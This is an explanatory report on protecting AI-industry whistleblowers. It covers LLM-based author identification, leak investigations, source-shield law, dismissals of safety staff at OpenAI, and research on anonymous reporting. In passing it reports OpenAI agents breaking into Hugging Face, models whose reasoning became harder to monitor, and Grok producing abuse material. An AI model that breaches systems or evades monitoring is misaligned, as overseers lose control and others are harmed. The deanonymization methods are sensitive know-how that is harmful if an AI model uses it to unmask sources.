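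Having an AI model rewrite the text first gives only partial protection. For a smaller set of private reviews, rewriting reduced the accuracy of two models from about 41% to about 15%. It made little difference for research papers, where Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. One reason is that rewriting leaves the subject matter intact. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of 34 recent papers and asked which researchers worked on the problem, it named one of the actual authors for 53% of the papers. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports more success with news articles when a model's own reasoning about the author guided the rewriting.

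An employer trying to identify a leaker has an easier task than the language models in the two experiments below, because it has a short list of suspects and years of their emails and chat messages. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review article, describes an experiment in which Llama3-70B chose among ten possible authors of film reviews and blog posts and was right about 85% of the time. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B was given only a paper's title and abstract and chose among five researchers in the same field. It was right about 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

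Both models are far weaker than current ones, so a company could probably do better today. But neither experiment compared a leaked message with colleagues' Slack messages, which are written in a different style from a careful warning about a dangerous model. The true author was also on the list in every test. If a company's access logs miss the source, the model may still name someone else.

People also reveal themselves through the facts they mention. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and gave the summaries to AI agents that could search the web. The agents identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were correct. Each search cost between one and four dollars. These users had linked their accounts to their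 LinkedIn profiles, so they had tried less hard to hide than a leaker would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate the share identified.

Lermen and colleagues' test on redacted interviews with scientists is closer to Judith's situation, because the participants described their own work. The agents appear to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, although Lermen and colleagues could check the matches only by hand.

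Judith's writing style can give her away to her company only if the company sees her own words. It won't see them if she writes to a reporter who keeps her message private and tells the story in his own way, but it will if she posts a warning online, the newspaper quotes her at length, or she uses the company's internal anonymous channel. The internal channel is the most awkward case, because nothing in SB 53 expressly stops the company from running the messages through a model to identify the writer.

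An accused employee could reply that models can also imitate people. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users. Among the 166 users it was very familiar with and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real person for 45%. A stylistic match is therefore weak proof that an employee wrote a message, particularly if a colleague had a reason to frame her.

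### Leak investigations at AI companies

OpenAI has reportedly automated part of the search for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises an account The Information obtained from a person familiar with the matter. The security team gives news articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can access internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model lists files or channels that may contain the published information, along with who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

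This amounts to the first step of the candidate-pool calculation, and automation makes it easy enough to repeat for every article. It would probably work best on a story that closely follows one document. A story pieced together from many conversations would match dozens of files with different readers.

OpenAI also has an insider risk team, which tries to keep model weights and other valuable information from leaving the company. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company dismissed some of the team's members in 2025 and said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew.

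Companies have good reasons to employ such people. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AI helped catch the employee accused of spying, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Several former employees were not surprised. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

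If security was as lax as they suggest, leakers in those years may have left fewer traces than they feared. OpenAI now has good reason to keep better records, and outsiders worried about model theft should want it to. But the logs that would expose a spy copying model weights would also expose Judith if she copied a test report.

Internal investigations can lead to people losing their jobs. OpenAI fired the three safety researchers after such an investigation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

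### Can a court make a journalist name a source?

If a company's own records narrow the search to four people, it might try to get the source's name from the reporter, which can work only if the reporter knows it. Gold warns that companies can bring expensive defamation suits to force journalists and advocacy groups to reveal their sources. She therefore advises whistleblowers to be wary of anyone who promises absolute anonymity, and suggests communicating through a lawyer.

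California's shield law, found in the state constitution and section 1070 of the Evidence Code, protects journalists unusually well. Courts cannot hold them in contempt for refusing to name a source or hand over unpublished material. In a civil case between other parties, this protection is close to absolute. It is weaker if the company sues the newspaper, because the court can then impose penalties other than contempt. A criminal defendant who needs the information for a fair trial can also sometimes overcome it. The law covers people who work for newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and news agencies, so a private safety organisation would find it hard to rely on.

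Apple tested this law after websites published details of an unreleased product in 2004. It sued the unknown leakers and tried to learn their names through the sites and an email provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the attempt. It held that the shield law covered the online writers, that a federal privacy statute barred the provider from handing over their emails, and that Apple had not done enough to find the leakers by other means. The ruling helped the press, but its last point is little comfort to insiders because it encourages a company to search its own systems and question its own staff before going to court.

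No federal statute gives journalists a similar right. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury. Many federal courts, including the appeals court that covers California, still recognise a qualified privilege in civil cases. A company can overcome that privilege by showing that the information is important to its case and unavailable elsewhere. If Judith's employer sued under the federal trade-secrets statute, a federal judge would generally apply the federal privilege rather than California's stronger law.

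In federal criminal investigations, the main restraint on identifying sources through reporters has been the Justice Department's own policy. From 2021 it largely barred prosecutors from using subpoenas or warrants to obtain reporters' records or testimony about their newsgathering. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that policy in April 2025, and prosecutors can again use such orders to look for the sources of leaks. The new rules still call for senior approval and describe these steps as extraordinary, but sources can't rely much on them because any attorney general can change them.

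On 14 January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Disciplinary complaint against Gordon D. Kromberg* (2026). Agents took two laptops, her phone, a voice recorder and other devices. They were investigating a government contractor accused of passing on classified material, and reportedly told Natanson she was not the target. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that the devices held material that could identify confidential sources unconnected to the case.

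AI staff seldom handle classified information, so a federal investigation into the leak of a safety test is unlikely. Prosecutors could treat the leak as theft of trade secrets, but they would generally have to prove that the source intended it to benefit someone other than the company economically. The greater danger to an AI insider is that an investigation into an unconnected leak exposes her. If she had written to the same reporter about an unsafe model, her messages could have been on the phone the FBI seized.

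The EU protects journalists' sources through a binding regulation, while the United States has a departmental policy. Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has generally applied since August 2025, forbids member states from making journalists reveal their sources, searching or monitoring journalists to identify their sources, or putting spyware on their devices. The ban also covers people who may know the source because of a regular or professional relationship with the journalist. Any exception must be allowed by law, justified by an overriding public interest in the particular case, and proportionate. A court or another independent authority must normally approve it in advance.

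An EU court can therefore weigh the public interest against protecting the source, which a California court usually cannot do in a civil case where the journalist is not a party. But Article 4 also restrains the police, whereas California's law cannot stop the FBI from carrying out a federal warrant. Article 4 has no force in American or British courts, so it would not help if Judith's company took The Guardian to court in London.

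None of these rules stops an employer from examining its own logs. California's shield law restrains courts and state officials, the Justice Department's policy covers federal prosecutors, and Article 4 binds the member states. EU data-protection law limits how closely employers may monitor their staff, but it does not generally forbid them from investigating a suspected leak.

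## What has happened to AI staff who disclosed concerns?

In OpenAI's two best-known disputes with safety staff, the employees had dealt with board members or outside researchers under their own names, so the company did not have to identify an anonymous source. The employees and OpenAI disagree about why it dismissed them, and no court appears to have ruled on either dispute.

### A dismissal and a resignation

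OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The company dismissed them for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relies on The Information.

Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors stealing its algorithmic secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy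 that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later, after a dispute about a different document. He had sent outside researchers his ideas on safety and security measures. He said this was normal practice at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timeline. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo.

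A lawyer had also questioned Aschenbrenner about his loyalty to the company and what he had been doing when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return, so the memo may not have been the only thing that counted against him. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, but it later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner's is the only public account of what the company told him.

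The main law available to him was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but weak security at a private company breaks no obvious law. S.1792, the federal bill still before Congress, would have fit his case much better. It covers reports of security lapses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, if they are made to somebody inside the company with authority to act, which is almost exactly what he says he did. OpenAI could still have cited the document he sent to outside researchers, which the bill would not protect. The case would then have depended on whether the company told him that the memo was the deciding factor. Anonymity could hardly have helped him, because colleagues and managers had already read the memo when he sent it to the board.

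Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. Employees who resign publicly give up their anonymity, but they can no longer be fired. The company can still give them a bad reference or sue them over confidential information, and they normally lose any unvested shares. They also stop seeing test results, so their knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

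The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

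OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it added that its investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it never dismisses employees for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI did not say in any of these statements what information each had mishandled.

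The researchers had published an open letter the day before, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of the company's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They also denied any improper dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and colleagues argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

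Each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given in private. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Koch and his co-authors quote Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, not of disclosing information. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. According to Koch and his co-authors, she said she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three dismissals may therefore have different explanations, although OpenAI announced them together and the press has mostly treated them as one case.

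Later reporting suggests that OpenAI may have been worried about security. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to restrict such information, even if the recipient is trustworthy. Three weeks after the dismissals, the Hindustan Times published *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing Signal messages to write to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

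Many people habitually turn on disappearing messages, which are deleted after a set time, so the setting is poor evidence that anyone shared a secret. But an innocent employee who uses it can't produce the deleted messages to prove her innocence. Signal's encryption also doesn't hide messages from an employer who is looking at one of the phones used in the conversation.

### Whether the law protected them

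Charlie Bullock of LawAI commented on the case within days. Nolan quotes him as saying he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom.

Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to how they talked to outsiders, and American law generally lets a company dismiss people for that. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, which makes the dismissal look unfair but doesn't give him protection under a whistleblower statute.

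They would have a stronger case in court if they could show that OpenAI was really punishing them for what they had said internally. As safety staff, they are probably covered employees under SB 53. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, which could bear on the risk that a model evades its developer's control. But they would have to show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger, and an argument with colleagues about research policy might not count.

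Congress or California could also write a narrower rule than the one Bullock opposes. It could protect what employees tell an evaluator the company brought in, provided the evaluator has agreed to keep the information confidential. This would address much of the worry about trade secrets. It would have covered Korbak's official conversations with METR, and perhaps some of the chats with Greenblatt, since OpenAI had let in both Redwood Research and METR for six days after the Hugging Face break-in.

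### What followed the dismissals

Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, and the researchers do not appear to have sued.

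California's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating OpenAI by early October. Their inquiries concern AI incidents and safety practices rather than the dismissals, so the public may learn a good deal about OpenAI's agents without finding out why three people lost their jobs.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It also said it agreed with the three that the whole industry had to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable. The researchers also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, but the three have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measurement of this effect. Staff had been willing to take public positions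 together before, and Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

Casar and his colleagues also raised an older, less-noticed case. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are right, the employees had found a real weakness and reported it to people who could fix it. Those people knew who the employees were, and nobody has alleged that the company punished them. The employees needed someone to act on the warning, and neither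 a submission tool nor a ban on retaliation would have ensured that.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to disparage it. He refused, risking about $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). This was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. He first told the story on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

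In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms of the agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published leaked company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

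AIWI cites a LessWrong post for the claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. That count greatly understates OpenAI's retreat, since many of the others may have been released without announcing it.

The people who gave Vox the documents remained unnamed, and they had a good chance of staying that way. OpenAI used similar paperwork for many departing employees, so the pool of possible sources was far larger than the twelve people who have read Judith's report. Readers could also understand a threat to take away a person's shares without trusting an unknown source's judgement about a model. Kokotajlo could not have been anonymous to OpenAI, because the company knew who had refused to sign.

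If California law in 2024 had banned lifelong promises not to criticise a company, he could have refused to make one without risking most of what his family owned. SB 53's rule on contracts is narrower than such a ban because it covers only protected disclosures.

Because he had not signed, Kokotajlo could speak freely afterwards. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. AIWI also credits his case with influencing SB 53 and S.1792, but it concedes on the same page that the direct link to policy is unknown, which is the safer claim.

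### The "Right to Warn" letter

The June 2024 open letter that introduced the phrase "right to warn" had 13 signatories, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Seven gave their names. Six of them had already left the company whose conduct they were discussing, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and they included every current OpenAI employee who signed.

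The text, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, asks companies to commit to dropping agreements that forbid criticism of risks and to setting up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asks them to support open criticism by staff and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

The unnamed signatories were anonymous to the public and presumably to OpenAI, but somebody who organised the letter must have known who they were, so in the terms used here they were confidential sources. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI ever identified them. The letter contained very few clues to their identities, because it described general worries that hundreds of employees might have shared and included no test results or internal documents.

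Platformer criticised the signatories for this lack of detail. The criticism is fair, since readers could not learn from the letter what any company had done wrong. But leaving out detail made the letter safer to sign. Signatories with confidentiality agreements could not lawfully say much, and every specific fact would have helped OpenAI identify those who signed anonymously.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline run for the company meets only part of the request, which was for a channel that also reached regulators and independent experts.

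The letter's subject may have given its authors more legal protection than a warning about a model would have. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of retaliation are working conditions, so the current employees among them could have tried to rely on federal labour law if OpenAI had identified and dismissed them.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

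These insiders had both anonymity and legal protection. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, and a tipster who wants a reward can stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer. Because they went to the SEC, they could also rely on the Dodd-Frank Act and Rule 21F-17, and the agency had the power to act on their complaint.

But they could use all this only because their complaint was about contracts, not a dangerous model. The complaint's effect is hard to judge because the SEC does not normally say whether it is investigating. Senator Grassley raised the matter with OpenAI that summer and introduced S.1792 the following year, but he had campaigned for whistleblowers for decades and may have done both without the complaint.

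### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that set out how the company's chatbots could behave. The document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. AIWI notes that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the passages were mistakes that did not fit its policies and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

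The effect was unusually fast. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation opened. Nobody has publicly identified whoever gave Reuters the document, and none of the whistleblower statutes that might have applied to Meta's staff would have protected a disclosure to a news agency. A rulebook of that length, approved by several departments, has many readers, so the source was much better hidden than Judith would be. Reuters also didn't need an expert to judge whether the rules were alarming. With a leaked cyber test, by contrast, the company could argue about safeguards and about what an untrained attacker could do.

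### AIWI's collection

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22 of them, six involving named people and 16 anonymous. Apart from Kokotajlo, the named people are Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Shane Jones of Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski of Tesla. Few of them warned about dangerous frontier models. For example, Poulson objected to a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and Krupski objected to safety problems with Tesla's cars.

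According to AIWI, the named people tried internal channels first, and the company changed something in every case. These cases don't show how likely an insider is to succeed, because people whose disclosures change nothing seldom become well-known whistleblowers. AIWI did not ask any of the companies to confirm the accounts. For example, it writes that Google pushed Gebru out after executives blocked her research, but Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation.

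Outcomes for the six people were mixed. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. One, apparently Jones, still works for the company concerned. Jones reported to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features.

Krupski's case gives the most reason to doubt that better statutes will be enough. His reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles, according to AIWI. He faced surveillance and sanctions at work, brought two legal cases and won both. The courts awarded him a total of about £10,000, less than two weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, and he remains unemployed.

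Poulson's case shows that a named and an unnamed source can help each other. The Intercept had already revealed the Chinese search engine project from leaked details when Poulson, a Google scientist, resigned over it. He could then explain his decision in interviews under his own name. Google eventually ended the project.

AIWI's anonymous cases are more recent, and more of them concern frontier AI. Six of the 16 involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. In April 2025 insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. They described dangerous capabilities that testers had found only after two months, when testing still lasted six. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI said that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request.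 A source also revealed OpenAI's system for tracing leaks, so at least one person who knew about the system thought talking was worth the risk.

Most of these people were probably confidential sources, but a few of the cases are not clearly disclosures by insiders. For example, AIWI includes the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An official's threat against the company played a larger part in that case than anything its engineers revealed.

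AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. That may well be right, but its numbers can't establish it, because it compares 16 anonymous cases from about one year with six named cases from most of a decade, and it selected both groups itself. Reporters have also covered AI companies far more intensively since 2024, which would bring in more anonymous sources even if insiders were no more willing to talk than before.

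### The sources nobody hears about

Anonymous sources who are never identified are very hard to count. Suppose that 50 insiders speak to reporters in a year and their companies identify two of them. Those two may make headlines, while the other 48 appear only as "people familiar with the matter". Anyone who judged the risk from the publicly named sources alone would conclude that companies identify every source.

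Companies sometimes catch leakers. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for leaking, though it did not say that any of the leaks concerned AI safety. Nobody can estimate a leaker's chance of dismissal from this figure without knowing how many others leaked and kept their jobs.

People who stayed silent are even harder to find. An OpenAI employee who read about the dismissals in October 2026 and decided not to ask an outside researcher about a worrying result will not appear in any collection of cases. Nor will someone who sent a newspaper a true but unverifiable tip that the reporter dropped. The known cases also include few people who could not afford the risk. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, but probably few of his colleagues were.

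The table below therefore covers only the people whose stories became public, and some of the answers depend on whose account is true.

| Case | Would better anonymity have changed the outcome? | Would better law have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | No. Colleagues and managers had already read it. | Plausibly, if his account is right. S.1792 would protect the memo, but not the document he sent to outside researchers. |
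| Coxon's resignation | No. He resigned publicly. | Probably not. Law could protect him from later retaliation, but he had chosen to leave. |
| Korbak and Balesni | Unlikely. Korbak was METR's official contact, and both worked with outsiders openly. | Only if it protected disclosures to outside evaluators, or if they could prove that OpenAI was punishing internal warnings. |
| Wang | No. Her alleged offence was opening an email. | Only if she could show that the email was a pretext. |
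| Two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring | No. Executives reportedly heard the warning and rejected it. | Not a ban on retaliation. A duty to monitor tests properly, with a regulator to enforce it, might have. |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | No. OpenAI knew who had refused. | Yes. A ban on such terms would have removed the threat to his shares. |
| Sources of the exit agreements | No. They stayed unnamed, and OpenAI changed its terms. | Little. Publicity worked within a week. |
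| Unnamed "Right to Warn" signatories | Little. They apparently stayed hidden, partly by leaving out details. | Plausibly. A right to disclose risks might have let them give evidence and sign their names. |
| Complainants to the SEC | Little. They were already unnamed. | Little for this complaint. A similar law for safety risks would have let insiders report more than contract terms. |
| Source of Meta's chatbot rules | No. Nobody has publicly identified the source, and Meta removed the passages. | Probably not, though protection might have brought the document out sooner. |
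| Krupski at Tesla | Possibly, if he could have reported without Tesla suspecting him. | Only with much larger compensation or help finding work. He won both cases and is still unemployed. |

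## What do studies show about anonymity, legal protection and the decision to report?

The known AI cases are too few and too varied to show why employees do or don't report. Research on other industries covers more cases, but most of it concerns fraud, and nearly all of it leaves out people who didn't report.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where the sources left a point unclear, the paper gives a range. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the higher counts it as a yes.

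Between 57 and 67% of these people suffered retaliation. Employers harassed at least 27% of them and unjustly dismissed at least 20%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57%, although it helped the careers of 17 to 30%.

Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, talked to The New York Times. Chelsea Manning, a soldier, sent documents to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner mailed a report to The Intercept. The fourth was the source of the Panama Papers, whose name is still unknown. Beri and Baker count Manning and Winner as exposed, but not Tamm, who had told the reporters that they did not have to go to jail to protect him.

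Two exposures among four people are too few to show how often anonymous AI sources get caught, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The cases of Tamm, Manning and Winner also differ from AI leaks because they disclosed government secrets, which brought in investigators with powers that no AI company has. Manning was exposed because she told a stranger online what she had done and he reported her, which had little to do with technology.

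The 13% figure is also a poor guide to how many whistleblowers want anonymity, because sources who stay unknown seldom appear on lists of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to this bias and to the effect of stress on judgement. By contrast, all 30 cases tracked in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* between March 2025 and February 2026 are anonymous, because AIWI was looking for anonymous cases.

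Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample contains only successes. It leaves out people whose reports changed nothing and people who never reported. This probably distorts the retaliation figure too, though the direction is unclear. An employer has more reason to punish someone who caused a scandal, but in some cases the punishment may have made the person famous.

Their data on what discouraged these 30 people are the most directly relevant to the choice between anonymity and legal protection. The last column below excludes the unclear cases.

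| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Share present where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 72% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 71% |
| Social cost, such as losing colleagues' respect | 14 | 7 | 9 | 67% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 29% |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7% |

Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were about equally common, and neither anonymity nor a ban on retaliation does much to reduce that doubt. But the table includes only people who eventually reported, so it would omit any deterrent strong enough to silence everyone who felt it.

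These people were also in a different position from most AI staff. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and the wrongdoing typically lasted around three years. At least two-thirds first reported it within a year of discovering it, which in many cases was soon enough to matter. Judith, by contrast, has four weeks, and only eleven colleagues have read her report.

### Do people believe anonymous reports?

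NAVEX, which sells hotline software, publishes yearly figures on the reports its customers receive. Roughly half are anonymous, and employers confirm a smaller share of those than of named reports. That could be because anonymous reporters have weaker evidence, because investigators cannot reach them with questions, or because employers put less effort into investigating their reports.

In an experiment, Jacob Rose and James Hunton asked more than 80 members of audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts for its board, to judge allegations from named and anonymous sources. According to *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010), a summary from the journal's publisher, members often put significant resources into a named allegation but did nothing about an identical anonymous one. They were especially likely to ignore an anonymous allegation that threatened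 a leader's reputation.

This result needs independent support, because Bentley University concluded in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in other research, and journals later retracted more than 30 of his papers. *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system* (Young, 2015) provides some support. Participants read simulated conversations between an investigator and an employee reporting financial wrongdoing. Letting the two exchange messages narrowed the gap in credibility between anonymous and named employees. However, Young was testing a feature of a system he had designed, and his participants, unlike members of a real board, had no reputations at stake.

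This gap would probably hurt Judith's report less than an accusation of fraud. Anyone at the company with access to the model can run her prompts and check whether it does what she describes without knowing who she is. A journalist cannot do that before the release, so her name and job matter much more to a newspaper. Inside the company, the greater problem may be that the people judging her report include those who approved the release.

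### What happens to anonymous reporters who lose their anonymity

Marcia Miceli of Ohio State University and her co-authors surveyed 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. About 8% said they had experienced retaliation, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short news item. Auditors who had complained anonymously but were later identified appeared more likely to face retaliation than those who had complained openly. Miceli suggested that managers see anonymous reporters as cowardly and disloyal, and resent not having had the chance to respond.

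Eight per cent of 490 is about 39 people, and only some of them can have reported anonymously at first, so the comparison uses very few cases. People may also choose anonymity because they have good reason to expect retaliation. In that case, those whose identities were exposed would fare worse even if their managers did not mind the anonymity.

If anonymity left Judith with a one-in-five chance of being identified, she would have done better to sign her name only if retaliation after exposure were, on average, more than five times as bad as retaliation for a signed report.

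The auditors' 8% is far below Beri and Baker's 57 to 67%. The difference is probably due in large part to fame and to the fact that reporting misconduct is an auditor's job. A safety tester is in a similar position to an auditor when she reports a bad result to her manager, but not when she tells a newspaper. Miceli's survey also found retaliation more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, or when the wrongdoing harmed the public. A warning that could delay a major release on safety grounds fits both descriptions fairly well.

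### Does legal protection bring better reports or only more of them?

Employers sometimes object that a worker who expects to lose her job can file a baseless complaint and claim protection as a whistleblower. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower protection*. Participants playing employees made more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones when protection depended only on what they said they believed. The fraudulent reports gave those playing prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against misconduct. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced these problems.

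The EU Directive and SB 53 both protect reasonable beliefs, so they are closer to the easy version, although the word "reasonable" excludes made-up claims. Frontier AI staff probably have less to gain from a false report than the participants did, because most could find another well-paid job. An engineer with a large block of shares about to vest might still be tempted to make one. Small teams help, because eleven colleagues would know if Judith had invented her test result.

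More reports can also be a good sign. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites research at George Washington University on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and a well-run company might both encourage complaints and break fewer laws.

Agencies can still receive more tips than they can handle. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, one for every 530 tips. Beri and Baker cite critics who think the 30 to 50 staff who sort these tips are far too few. Beri and Baker also argue that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. If they often succeeded, companies would expect fines whatever they did and would have no reason to obey the law. An agency for frontier AI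 would receive fewer tips because so few people work in the field, but it would need staff who can understand a test report, and they are expensive.

### Would money help?

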